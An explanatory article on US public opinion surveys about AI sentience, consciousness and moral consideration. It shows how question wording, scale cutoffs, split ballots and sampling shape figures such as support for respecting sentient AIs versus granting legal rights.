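# Public attitudes toward moral consideration for AI systems, and how question wording changes the answers

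## What the surveys measure and how a wording effect is shown

Since about 2020, researchers have been asking the public whether AI systems could have feelings, how people should treat them if they did, and whether anyone should build such systems. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found that about three quarters of the US adults who had an opinion in 2021 agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. But in a June 2026 poll, only about one US voter in ten would make AI eligible for legal rights or personhood.

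Both figures can be right even if nobody changed their mind. The questions went to different samples in different years, and one was about granting respect, which requires little of people, while the other was about granting a legal status, which could require a great deal. It helps to know what these terms mean before asking how much of the gap comes from the wording.

### The concepts, with a question for each

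*Moral consideration* means counting a being's interests for its own sake when deciding how to act. A person who leaves a neighbour's robot alone because the neighbour paid for it is considering the neighbour's interests, not the robot's. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave respondents much the same definition and added that the consideration need not match what a human gets. The AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute (a US research organisation) has run since 2021, includes a similar idea in the statement "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle." The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests count. The questionnaire did not explain the term, and Pauketat and colleagues allow that some people may have misunderstood it.

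*Sentience* is the capacity to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. AIMS includes a plain question about it: "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?"

*Consciousness*, or subjective experience, is broader than sentience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant would be conscious but not sentient. One AIMS item reads: "To what extent does the average robot have consciousness?"

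*AI welfare* is how well or badly things go for an AI system itself, if it has interests at all. Whether the system is dangerous to people is a separate matter, though the same questionnaire often covers both. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake", including AI systems with subjective experience. They told respondents that protecting a group's welfare means protecting its "rights, interests, and/or well-being". This definition is so broad that someone who would spare an AI pain but never give it rights has to record both opinions on a single scale.

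*Legal personhood* is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. It does not require feelings, since companies have it as well as humans and can own buildings and lose lawsuits. AIMS has no item that names legal personhood. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a supplementary survey with the nearest item, which asked people whether, if a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) develops the capacity to suffer, "we must respect their personhood". The item omits the word "legal", so a respondent could easily read it as a call to treat the model politely. AIMS also has a statement about granting "legal rights", which need not amount to personhood. Dreksler and colleagues came closer to legal personhood when they asked whether an AI with subjective experience should have some civil and political rights, and gave citizenship,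 contracts and voting as examples.

### The two main surveys

AIMS is a repeated survey of US adults. In each main wave, the researchers ask a new sample nearly the same questions, and people who have taken one wave cannot take the next. They recruit through commercial panels such as Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo, aim to match census proportions for age, gender, region, ethnicity, income and education, and then weight the answers to correct any remaining imbalance. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports a margin of error of about 3 percentage points for each of the 2021 and 2023 samples.

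The questionnaire uses the term "robots/AIs" throughout, which the researchers defined as "intelligent entities built by humans". They listed robots, virtual copies of human brains and problem-solving computer programs, with or without a body, present or future. The term therefore covers both a robot vacuum cleaner and an uploaded person. They defined sentience as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". Respondents saw the definitions at the start and again on every page where the terms came up.

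Most of the moral items are agree-disagree statements with six numbered answers, no midpoint, and a separate "no opinion" option. Pauketat and colleagues leave out the "no opinion" answers when they report the percentage who agree, so "three quarters agreed" means three quarters of those who gave an opinion. On the items about how to treat sentient AIs, an average of 17% of respondents chose "no opinion" in 2021.

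The second main wave ran in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) describes the method as identical to that of 2021 apart from one minor wording change. The supplement ran between May and July 2023 and focused more on risk and safety. The results of the late 2024 wave came out in February 2026 in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026), which compares them with results from a second sample, recruited through the platform Prolific.

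| Sample | Fieldwork | People | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS main 2021 | November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| AIMS main 2023 | April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| AIMS supplement 2023 | May–July 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |
| AIMS main 2024 | November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |
| Dreksler and colleagues, US public | May 2024 | 825 | – |
| Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers | May 2024 | 582 | – |

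The last column reflects weighting, which reduces precision because it makes some people's answers count for more than others'. The 2021 sample of 1,232 people was about as precise as a sample of 942 that needed no weights.

Dreksler and colleagues ran their survey once, from 8 to 30 May 2024. For the public sample, 838 US adults began the survey through Prolific. The paper analyses answers from 825 of them, excluding twelve who failed an attention check and one who left before reaching it. For the expert sample, the researchers randomly drew 10,550 names from a list of people who had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022. Of the 9,407 who received the email, 6.2% were included in the sample. That response rate is low, but the invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so interest in machine consciousness is unlikely to have determined who answered. Each person saw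 only part of the questionnaire. About 340 members of the public rated each possible protection or right, which gives a percentage near 50 a margin of error of about 5 points.

This survey centres on subjective experience, which it defined for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". The definition also mentioned perceiving and feeling, including feeling pleasure and pain, and respondents could hover over the term to see a reminder. This is a looser test than the one in AIMS, because an AI that perceives but never enjoys or suffers anything would meet this definition but not the AIMS one. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a definition which stresses pleasure and pain may make people more sceptical that an AI could qualify. Belief figures from the two surveys are therefore not interchangeable.

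### Why two polls are not enough

A *wording effect* is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded, when the subject of the question stays the same. Subtracting the result of one poll from that of another with different wording is hardly ever enough to show one.

In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 71.1% agreed that *sentient* robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect. In the 2023 supplement, the researchers dropped the word "sentient", and 55.7% agreed that robots/AIs deserve respect. Anthis and colleagues give the gap as 15.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.1 to 19.7. The change in wording may not explain the whole gap, because the supplement also ran later in the year, with different respondents, and opened with questions about the risks, safety and development of AI before asking how people should treat AIs. Pauketat and colleagues reused the items partly to compare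 a moral framing with a safety framing.

Answers can differ between surveys even when the wording is identical. Both surveys included the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs," and 61.5% agreed in the main survey, compared with 69.5% in the supplement. Anthis and colleagues list the supplement's later date, the different questions around the statement and random variation as possible reasons for the 8-point gap, but they cannot tell which is responsible. The supplement also repeated, word for word, a question from the polling firm YouGov on whether AI might end the human race. In the supplement 51.5% were concerned, compared with 46% in YouGov's poll.

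The word "sentient" probably had a substantial effect on answers to the respect item, because a 15-point difference is large, but the size of that effect can't be determined from these two surveys.

A change of wording can also spoil a comparison over time. AIMS asks people how many years it will be until AIs are sentient. In 2021, respondents typed 0 for "never" and −1 for "it has already happened"; in 2023, the researchers swapped the codes. The answers changed between the two waves. Opinion may well have changed, since ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime, but some people may also have typed the wrong number in one year or the other. Anthis and colleagues advise caution, which seems right.

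### The split ballot

A *split-ballot experiment* tests whether wording changes the answers. The researcher draws one sample and randomly assigns each person one version of the question. Both halves come from the same panel, answer in the same weeks and see the same earlier pages. Random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of older people, Democrats and science-fiction readers in each half, and it also tends to balance traits that nobody thought to measure. If the halves answer differently, the cause is either the version of the question or chance.

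The luck of the draw is something one can calculate. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares who agree in the two halves, and n₁ and n₂ for the number of people in each. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that sampling alone would add or take away, is

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that.

In an invented example, 1,000 people answer a question about protecting AI systems. The question says "AI" for 500 of them and "machine" for the other 500. In the "AI" group, 50% agree, compared with 44% in the "machine" group.

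- For the "AI" half, 0.50 × 0.50 / 500 = 0.000500.
- For the "machine" half, 0.44 × 0.56 / 500 = 0.000493.
- The sum is 0.000993, and its square root is 0.0315, or 3.15 percentage points.
- Multiplied by 1.96, this gives a margin of about 6.2 points.

The gap is 6 points and the margin of error is 6.2, so the gap could be due to chance. It could also be real, and even large, because the data fit any true difference from slightly below zero to about 12 points. With 530 people in each half and the same percentages, the gap would have slightly exceeded the margin, which is a reason not to treat statistical significance as a strict cutoff.

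The difference between the results from two halves of a sample has a wider margin of error than either result alone, because it combines the error of both. A half with 500 people has a margin of about 4.4 points on its own result. Readers of polls often mistakenly apply the margin printed for a single figure to the difference.

For the two results on the ban on AI sentience, 61.5% of 1,169 people and 69.5% of 1,099 people, the formula gives a margin of about 4 points. Weighting and the missing "no opinion" answers would widen it a little. The observed gap was 8 points, so sampling luck is a poor explanation for the whole of it, and wording cannot explain any of it because both surveys used the same wording. Something else about the two surveys moved the answers. If the questions had been worded differently, a hasty reader would have taken a gap of this size for a wording effect.

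With a margin of this kind, about one comparison in twenty will also look significant when nothing has changed, and these surveys contain many questions. Pauketat and colleagues made 93 comparisons between the 2021 and 2023 waves, so they could expect four or five "significant" changes by chance alone. Nine remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Support for the ban on AI sentience rose from 57.7% to 61.5% over the same period, with a p-value of 0.046. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but in the analysis by Anthis and colleagues the change narrowly missed significance after their correction.

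Random assignment can show that different versions of a question changed the answers, but not that the wording was responsible, because the versions may also describe different situations. Dreksler and colleagues asked respondents to imagine working in 2034 at a tech company whose largest AI model may have subjective experience, and to say whether they would support the project. They randomly assigned respondents to read only that, to read also that the company had no safeguards against the model having painful experiences, or to read also that it had such safeguards. This is a proper split ballot, but the versions describe different companies, so if support varies, the reason may simply be that people care about safeguards.

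Their forecasting questions come closer to testing the form of a question alone, because both versions measure the same belief. Some respondents gave the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a fixed year, and others gave the year by which that probability would reach a fixed level. After the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts from the two forms did not differ significantly.

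The parts of a question most likely to do so are these:

- The belief it takes for granted. A statement about "sentient robots/AIs" leaves a person who thinks such things impossible with little to choose except "no opinion" or playing along. Pauketat and colleagues accept that their survey likely implied that AI sentience was possible.
- The protection or policy it names, from respect to legal rights, or from "safeguards" to a global ban.
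- The noun for the system. "Robot", "AI" and "large language model" call up different pictures.
- The description attached to the noun, such as whether the system can suffer, what it looks like or how independently it acts.
- The answers on offer. AIMS has no neutral middle on its agreement scale; Dreksler and colleagues provided one, with "I don't know" beside it.
- Whatever the respondent has just read, including definitions, arguments and earlier questions.
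- The people who receive it, since the same sentence can get one answer from a census-balanced panel and another from Prolific users or AI researchers.

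## Whether people think AI systems are or could be conscious

Questions about how to treat sentient AI assume that it could exist. Researchers have also asked people directly whether they think it does, and for 2023 the published share who think so ranges from one in ten to two in three. Both figures come from US adults answering questions about ChatGPT at about the same time.

### Two in three, or one in ten

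The larger figure comes from the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. In mid-2023 they asked 300 US residents to read a short description of ChatGPT and rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Of the participants, 33% chose 1 and 67% chose a higher number.

Publicity and press coverage made the result sound stronger. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, announced that two thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have "some degree of consciousness". Colombatto added that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality." Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opened with the claim that most people believe large language models have conscious experiences "just like humans".

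The 67% includes everyone who picked a number above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, so someone who picked 2 counts the same as someone who picked 100.

Suppose ten people rate how conscious ChatGPT is and give these ratings: 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 90. Seven of the ten chose a rating above the minimum of 1, so 70% "attribute some consciousness" to it. Two gave a rating of at least 50, and one gave a rating above 50. The median is 4 and the mean is 18.3. A journalist could accurately report the share of believers as 70%, 20% or 10% if they also stated the cutoff.

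Real ratings show a similar pattern. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) used the same scale again in July and August 2024, with 410 US adults from Prolific. This time 57% rated ChatGPT above 1, but the median rating was 6 and the mean was 21.5. These figures imply that the people who rated it above 1 gave an average of only about 37.

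The published mean of 21.5 also limits how many people could have leaned towards yes. At most about 41% of the sample can have chosen a number in the upper half of the scale, and only if they all chose 51 and nearly everyone else chose 1 or 2. The true share is probably well below that. So a majority attributed consciousness to ChatGPT if any answer above 1 counts, but a minority did if only answers above the midpoint count.

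If even a small chance of feeling calls for some care, it is still worth knowing how many people rule out AI consciousness completely. In 2023 only a third did. The accurate description of that result is that two thirds did not rule it out. Colombatto and colleagues use roughly that language in their 2025 paper, writing that the majority attributed "some possibility" of consciousness.

The smaller figure comes from a question with three possible answers. The 2023 AIMS supplement asked, "Do you think ChatGPT is sentient?" Of the respondents, 10% said yes, 53% said no and 36% were not sure, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same three AIMS samples. Even counting the unsure respondents as yes, the total is 46%, about 20 points below the 67% that Colombatto and Fleming found.

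If the two samples held similar views, about a fifth of people would answer "no" to a plain question but not choose the bottom of a 100-point scale. Those answers are consistent, because someone whose rating is 3 can reasonably say "No, I don't think so."

No one randomly assigned respondents to the two formats, so the size of the format's effect is uncertain. The samples also came from different panels, and "sentient" is a narrower word than "conscious". But these differences seem unlikely to explain most of the gap between 10% and 67%, since moving the cutoff on a single scale changes the percentage so much.

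### One in five, wave after wave

AIMS has asked a more general question in every wave: whether any robots/AIs that currently exist are sentient.

| AIMS sample | Question | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main 2021 | Any current robot/AI | 18% | 43% | 38% |
| Main 2023 | Any current robot/AI | 19% | 42% | 39% |
| Supplement 2023 | Any current robot/AI | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Supplement 2023 | ChatGPT | 10% | 53% | 36% |
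| Main 2024 | Any current robot/AI | 17% | 45% | 38% |

(Anyone who looks up the main 2023 result should know that the text of the 2024 paper has 24.2% for "no". The three answers would then fall well short of 100%. The paper's chart has 42%.)

In the supplement, the same people answered the question about any AI and the question about ChatGPT, so a difference between panels cannot explain why twice as many said yes to the general question. Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient should also think that some existing AI is, but a person can say yes to the general question without thinking so of ChatGPT, a particular program that many respondents had tried. They might have in mind a companion robot, a laboratory system the public has never heard of, or no particular system at all. The AIMS definition of robots/AIs even includes virtual copies of human brains.

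The "not sure" answers deserve more attention than they usually get. *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, Sentience Institute's press release for the 2023 results, reports in its opening summary that 20% of people think some AIs are already sentient and 10% think ChatGPT is. A reader could easily assume that the other 80% think no AI is sentient, but nearly half of them said they were not sure. In every wave, people who said no AI is sentient outnumbered those who said some are by more than two to one, and people who were not sure outnumbered those who said some are by nearly as much.

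Between the 2021 and 2023 waves, ChatGPT was released and people argued publicly over Google engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Yet the share of people who think that some AI is sentient stayed between 17% and 20%, a range small enough for sampling error to explain.

Answers to other questions in the same surveys did change. AIMS respondents rated how much current AIs have certain mental capacities, on a slider from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). Between 2021 and 2023, the mean for "having feelings" rose from 33.7 to 36.5, and the mean for "experiencing emotions" rose from 34.3 to 36.8. Neither change is large, but Anthis and colleagues found both statistically significant, and both means were higher than the research team had predicted.

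A slider can register a shift like this when a yes-or-no question can't. Someone who moves from 20 to 25 on "having feelings" would have answered "no" to the sentience question both times. The slider is therefore better for detecting gradual change, while the three-way question is better for estimating how many people hold a belief they would state outright. However, four further ratings on a 0–10 scale, including one on whether the average robot has consciousness (a mean of 3.2 in 2023), did not change significantly.

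The ratings of ChatGPT seem to have gone the other way a year later. In the 2024 sample of Colombatto and colleagues, 43% chose the bottom of the scale, up from 33% thirteen months earlier. With samples of 410 and 300 people, the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Participants in the newer study also played a game in which they guessed which of two countries had more people and then received advice under ChatGPT's name. The game does not look like the reason for the lower ratings, because the roughly half who rated ChatGPT's consciousness before playing gave an average rating of 18.7, compared with 24.2 among those who played first. People may have become more sceptical as chatbots became familiar, or the two samples may have contained different kinds of people.

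### How likely, or how much?

A rating of 6 out of 100 has at least two possible meanings. The person may think there is a 6% chance that ChatGPT is conscious, or they may feel sure that it has an inner life, but only about 6% of a full one. The labels on the scale fit the first reading better, since "clearly" expresses certainty, and Live Science also explained the scale in terms of confidence. The University of Waterloo used the second reading when it wrote of a "degree" of consciousness. Participants may also have differed in how they read the scale, and the ratings don't show which meaning each person intended.

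Dreksler and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking for a probability. In May 2024, the median member of the US public put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 5%, and the mean was 16%. The ChatGPT ratings from that summer were similar, with a median of 6 and a mean of 21.5. That would make sense if most people treated the 1–100 scale as a probability, but one similarity between two surveys is weak evidence, especially since the surveys asked about different things.

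In both surveys the mean is at least three times the median, because most people gave ratings near the bottom of the scale and a minority gave high ones. The mean alone would suggest that the public is mildly inclined to believe in AI consciousness, but the typical person is close to saying no.

People also distinguish sharply between intelligence and feeling in AI systems. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT on ten capacities connected with intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten connected with experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants' ratings of consciousness were more closely related to their ratings of experience than to those of intelligence. This suggests that people who credited ChatGPT with consciousness meant that it has something like feelings, not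 just that it gives good answers.

AIMS shows the same order with a smaller gap. In the main 2023 sample, respondents gave current AIs an average rating of 67 for thinking analytically and 37 for having feelings. By comparison, 19% of the same sample said that some current AI is sentient. The 37 is an average rating, so it doesn't mean that 37% of people believe AIs have feelings.

Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they would grant it at least some moral consideration. The public's median answer was 67%, while the typical respondent put the chance that existing systems have subjective experience at 5%. By the 67% standard, someone who rates ChatGPT at 6 is not confident enough that it is conscious to grant it moral consideration.

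### What people expect later

The numbers are much higher for forecasts. The table gives the median answers to both forms of Dreksler and colleagues' forecasting question, one with a fixed year and one with a fixed probability, and to a question about how likely it is that no AI system will ever have subjective experience.

| Question | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
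| Probability by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Probability by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Probability that none ever will | 25% | 10% |
| Year when the probability reaches 10% | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year when the probability reaches 50% | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year when the probability reaches 90% | 2075 | 2100 |

The jump from 5% to 30% in ten years is remarkable given that most people firmly deny current systems have any experience. Most of those who doubt that today's AI is conscious do not think machines are inherently incapable of consciousness.

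Some people think AI systems will have subjective experience, but only after 2100. On average, the public gave a 58% probability that it would happen by 2100 and a 37% probability that it never would, which leaves about 5% for any time after 2100. People who doubt that AI will have subjective experience this century mostly seem to doubt that it ever will.

The two forms of the question agree reasonably well in the middle of the range, since a probability of 50% in 2050 fits between 30% in 2034 and 60% in 2100. For later dates, the answers contradict each other, because the public's median is 60% by 2100 on one form and 90% by 2075 on the other.

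The most likely explanation is that people who had to supply a year could not choose "never". Someone who sees a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience cannot accurately give a year for 90%, because in their view the probability never exceeds 75%. They can set the doubt aside and name a year in this century, or enter a very distant one. Respondents seem to have done both, since the median for 90% was 2075 but the mean was 2282, which requires some very distant years. Dreksler and colleagues consider the form that required a year less reliable for the same reason. The two forms did not differ significantly after curve-fitting, which is reassuring about the middle of the forecasts, but the 90% row deserves little weight.

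The public's median confidence in its forecasts was 52 on a scale from 0 to 100 ("somewhat confident"). The median forecast for 2100 was 60%, but individual answers had a standard deviation of 36 points, so many respondents gave probabilities near 0% and many others near 100%.

AIMS respondents also estimated when AIs would be sentient, and gave much earlier dates. They typed a number of years, and the median in 2023 was five, or 2028. Giving one number meant reducing a range of possibilities to a single guess, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether to give the earliest plausible date or the most likely one. Medians also depend on how "never" answers are handled. For the supplement's questions about artificial general intelligence, human-level AI and superintelligence, Pauketat and colleagues excluded those answers before calculating the medians. The results therefore describe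 only people who expect these technologies to arrive, and are earlier than they would be with the sceptics included.

When AIMS respondents were asked for a probability, their answers were much closer to those Dreksler and colleagues collected. In 2021, they put the chance of sentient AI within the next 100 years at about 60% overall.

Public opinion is divided on whether AI systems could be sentient or conscious when the question sets no date. AIMS asked whether it "could ever be possible" for robots/AIs to be sentient, and yes, no and not sure each drew between about a quarter and two fifths of respondents in all three samples from 2021 and 2023. YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) asked 3,516 US adults how likely it is that some AI systems "will eventually develop consciousness". Their answers split into six groups of 28%, 25%, 17%, 12%,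 10% and 8%, so any claim about what most Americans think would have to combine at least two of them. No answer came near a majority even though the wording is about as permissive as it could be, since "some" requires only one kind of system and "eventually" sets no deadline.

Dreksler and colleagues also found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no capability on the list that most AI researchers thought required it. If someone who believes therapy requires subjective experience encounters a chatbot that is good at therapy, they might conclude that the chatbot has experiences or that therapy never required them. A survey from 2024 can't show which conclusion people will reach.

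### Systems that people can only imagine

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* (Ladak and Caviola, 2025) reports one main experiment and four supplementary ones, all preregistered, with 3,455 participants in total. Participants imagined interacting with future AI systems so advanced that nobody could tell them from humans by their behaviour, appearance or functioning, then judged how conscious such systems would be. Forecasting questions, by contrast, leave respondents to imagine the future system for themselves.

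On average, survey respondents rated AI systems as hardly conscious at all. They rated even the most advanced AI close to an ant, and far below a chimpanzee or a human.

A rating of 6 or 20 on an abstract scale is hard to interpret, as the ChatGPT studies show. If the same people also rate an ant, a chimpanzee and a human, the reader can see what they meant by a low number. The ant is a useful comparison because many people would allow that ants might feel something, but few would change their behaviour for an ant's sake. If the public rates a human-like AI at the same level as an ant, counting every rating above zero as belief in AI consciousness would be technically correct but would badly misrepresent what people think.

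Several details of the scenario raised the ratings:

- experts endorsed the claim that the system was conscious;
- the participant formed an emotional connection with it during the interaction;
- the system was an exact digital copy of a human brain;
- it had a physical body;
- it had started out as a human and gradually become an AI, while keeping its memories and other psychological traits.

The gradual transition had the largest effect, plausibly because the person is conscious at the start and a sceptic has to say when that consciousness went away, whereas with an ordinary AI participants have to be persuaded that a machine has become conscious. The copied brain has the same structure but not the continuous history, which evidently leaves more room for doubt.

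The effect of expert endorsement has more immediate practical importance, because experts regularly make statements about AI consciousness. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most members of the public rated the opinions of technical AI researchers, of neuroscientists and psychologists, and of AI ethics researchers as "very" or "extremely" important for deciding whether an AI has subjective experience. The AI researchers surveyed gave a median estimate of 1% for the chance that current systems have it. Part of the public's scepticism may come from experts like these, so it could weaken if they changed their minds.

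In the earlier ChatGPT study, Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. In the University of Waterloo's announcement, Colombatto took this to demonstrate that "a conversation alone" can lead us to see a mind. But a correlation can't demonstrate that, because people who already find the chatbot person-like may use it more, and younger or more enthusiastic people may both use it more and attribute more consciousness to it. Experiments do point in the same direction. Besides Ladak and Caviola's result on emotional connection, Colombatto and colleagues cite work in which reading as few as three answers from such systems led people to attribute greater mental capacities to them.

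In one survey, people put the probability of AI with subjective experience by 2100 at 60%. In another, people judged an AI indistinguishable from a human to be about as conscious as an ant. Different people answered, and the surveys differ in other ways, but the two results are also compatible. The forecast was about whether at least one system, of any design, will have any subjective experience by 2100, so a system with the inner life of an ant would count. In the scenario, respondents rated how conscious one particular system was. A person can expect some machine to be conscious eventually and still not think the one described to them is. Given how human-like the described machines were, the low ratings also suggest that human-like behaviour alone will not persuade most people.

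Ladak and Caviola found that many participants gave the more advanced systems very low ratings while others gave very high ones. Average ratings hide this disagreement. If 80 people out of 100 give a rating of 2 and the other 20 give a rating of 90, the mean is 19.6, almost the same as if all 100 were mildly doubtful and gave a rating of 20. But a fifth of the divided group would attribute rich inner lives to AI systems, while the rest would attribute almost no inner life to them. Ladak and Caviola expect views to diverge in this way as AI systems become more capable and human-like.

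## What people would grant: respect, welfare protection, legal rights, personhood

Most people doubt that any current AI system can feel, and they disagree about whether a future one will. To learn how people would treat a machine with feelings, researchers usually ask them to suppose that one exists and say what it should be given. They either ask about "sentient robots/AIs" or begin the question with "Assuming you were confident that an AI system had subjective experience".

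Support depends heavily on what people are asked to grant. In the main 2023 AIMS survey, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 38% would grant them legal rights. The same people answered both questions in the same sitting, so differences between samples or dates cannot explain the gap.

### From torture to legal rights

The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed with each statement in 2023, excluding "no opinion" answers. Anthis and colleagues worded each statement two ways, with "sentient" in the main survey and without it in the supplement.

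| Statement | Sentient AIs | All AIs |
|---|---|---|
| "Torturing (sentient) robots/AIs is wrong." | 76.4% | 60.7% |
| "(Sentient) robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect." | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| "Physically damaging (sentient) robots/AIs without their consent is wrong." | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Support for developing welfare standards to protect them | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| "I support campaigns against the exploitation of (sentient) robots/AIs." | 55.8% | 53.0% |
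| Support for asking governments and companies to fund research that protects them | 52.0% | 41.8% |
| "Re-programming (sentient) robots/AIs without their consent is wrong." | 45.2% | 29.7% |
| "(Sentient) robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle." | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| "I support granting legal rights to (sentient) robots/AIs." | 37.7% | 26.8% |
| "I would consider joining a public demonstration against the mistreatment of (sentient) robots/AIs." | 35.6% | 29.3% |

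In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, Pauketat and colleagues found 74.9% agreement on respect and 48.3% on inclusion in the moral circle. Both figures were about 4 points lower in 2023, but neither change was statistically significant. Support for legal rights was 37.2% in 2021 and hardly changed by 2023.

Support tends to be lower for statements that would require more of people. Few people want to torture a robot, so they give up nothing by calling it wrong. Welfare standards would bind the companies that build and run these systems. Legal rights could require almost anything, because the statement doesn't specify which rights.

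Agreement with a statement seems to depend less on whether it mentions the law than on what it would stop people from doing. The item on re-programming is about right and wrong rather than law, yet agreement with it was 20 points lower than with the item on physical damage. This is probably because people re-program software to repair, update and correct it, and needing a machine's consent to do so would take away much of their control over it. Just under half (47.9%) would ban using sentient AIs for labour without their consent, which would also take away something people want from machines.

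The item about joining a demonstration, the only one that involved acting in person, drew the least support. More than half of respondents would ask governments and companies to pay for protective research, while about a third would consider attending a protest. Since saying "would consider" is not a commitment, the number who would go must be far smaller.

The low support for "legal rights" does not seem to depend on that exact phrase. In the supplement, 39.4% of respondents supported a "bill of rights" for sentient AIs, within 2 points of the main survey's result for "legal rights".

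The two columns come from separate surveys, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to the effect of the word "sentient", but the items rank in nearly the same order in both. Agreement is 33 points lower for legal rights than for respect when the statement specifies sentient AIs, and 29 points lower when it covers all AIs. For most items, agreement is 8 to 19 points lower without the word "sentient". Agreement therefore seems to depend more on what people are asked to grant than on whether the question says the system can feel.

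The row on campaigns against exploitation hardly differs between the columns. Support was 55.8% for sentient AIs and 53.0% for all AIs, a gap small enough to be chance. Some respondents may have taken "exploitation of robots/AIs" to mean people misusing AI to harm other people, which is objectionable whether or not the AI feels anything.

### Protections with the details filled in

Dreksler and colleagues described each protection in more detail. In May 2024, they asked roughly 340 members of the US public whether an AI system should have each of the following protections, assuming the respondents were confident that it had subjective experience.

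| The AI system should... | Agree | Disagree | Neither, or don't know | Agree, of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be cared for and protected, as people treat their pets" | 55% | 24% | 21% | 69% |
| "Be respected and treated the same as other people" | 49% | 33% | 18% | 60% |
| Have "computing rights", such as updates, energy and self-development | 49% | 29% | 22% | 63% |
| "Have protection under the law from harm and mistreatment" | 48% | 28% | 23% | 63% |
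| Have some civil and political rights, such as citizenship, contracts and voting | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| Have autonomy to "act freely and not be under the control of others" | 33% | 51% | 16% | 39% |
| "Be held accountable for its actions" | 77% | 10% | 13% | 88% |
| Have a responsibility to treat all other beings well | 85% | 6% | 9% | 93% |

The last column leaves out the neutral and "don't know" answers, which makes it easier to compare with the AIMS percentages. The comparison is still approximate, because some people who chose "neither" would have picked a side if the question had required it.

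Support for care, equal respect, computing rights and legal protection is between 48% and 55%, and the last three are too close together to rank. The only large drop, of about 13 points, is to civil and political rights and autonomy, which more people opposed than supported.

The two unpopular items would give an AI power to act. A system that can vote, sign contracts or ignore its owner's instructions can affect what happens to people, whereas a well-maintained system that nobody may mistreat is still under human control. "Computing rights" does include "self-development", which sounds less compatible with human control, but a respondent could easily have answered with the updates and electricity it also covers in mind. The word "rights" cannot be what puts people off, since "computing rights" was as popular as legal protection from harm. Expense doesn't explain the difference in support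 either, because energy and updates cost money.

If legal personhood means being able to hold both rights and duties, respondents were much more willing to impose the duties than to grant the rights. While 77% would hold the system accountable for its actions, only 33% would let it act free of other people's control, so at least 44% supported accountability but not that freedom. This combination isn't absurd, since many employees and soldiers are also accountable for what they do under some degree of control by others.

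The two surveys also suggest that people distinguish "legal rights" from "protection under the law." In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 63% of those who took a side supported legal protection from harm and mistreatment, compared with 38% in AIMS for legal rights. A law against cruelty can protect an animal without giving it rights, and many people seem to want something similar for sentient AI. The size of the gap is uncertain because the surveys' samples, dates and definitions differ, but those differences probably don't explain all 25 points.

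### AI, animals and the environment

AIMS respondents also rated animals and the environment on the same two statements: that they deserve to be included in the moral circle, and that their welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world. In both 2021 and 2023, average agreement was much lower for AIs than for animals or the environment. Pauketat and colleagues found that which of the three the moral-circle statement named accounted for about a quarter of the variation in answers to it in 2023.

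People are also less likely to have an opinion about AIs than about animals or the environment. In 2021, about 4% chose "no opinion" on the animal items and 5% on the environment items, while Pauketat and colleagues found that 17% did so on the treatment of sentient AIs.

The comparison in Dreksler and colleagues' survey is easier to picture. They asked 765 members of the public whether society should protect the welfare of several groups "for their own sake":

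- 96% agreed for humans, and 91% for both animals and the environment.
- 49% agreed for business corporations and organisations.
- 43% agreed for AI systems with subjective experience, and 32% disagreed.
- 22% agreed for AI systems without subjective experience, and 53% disagreed.

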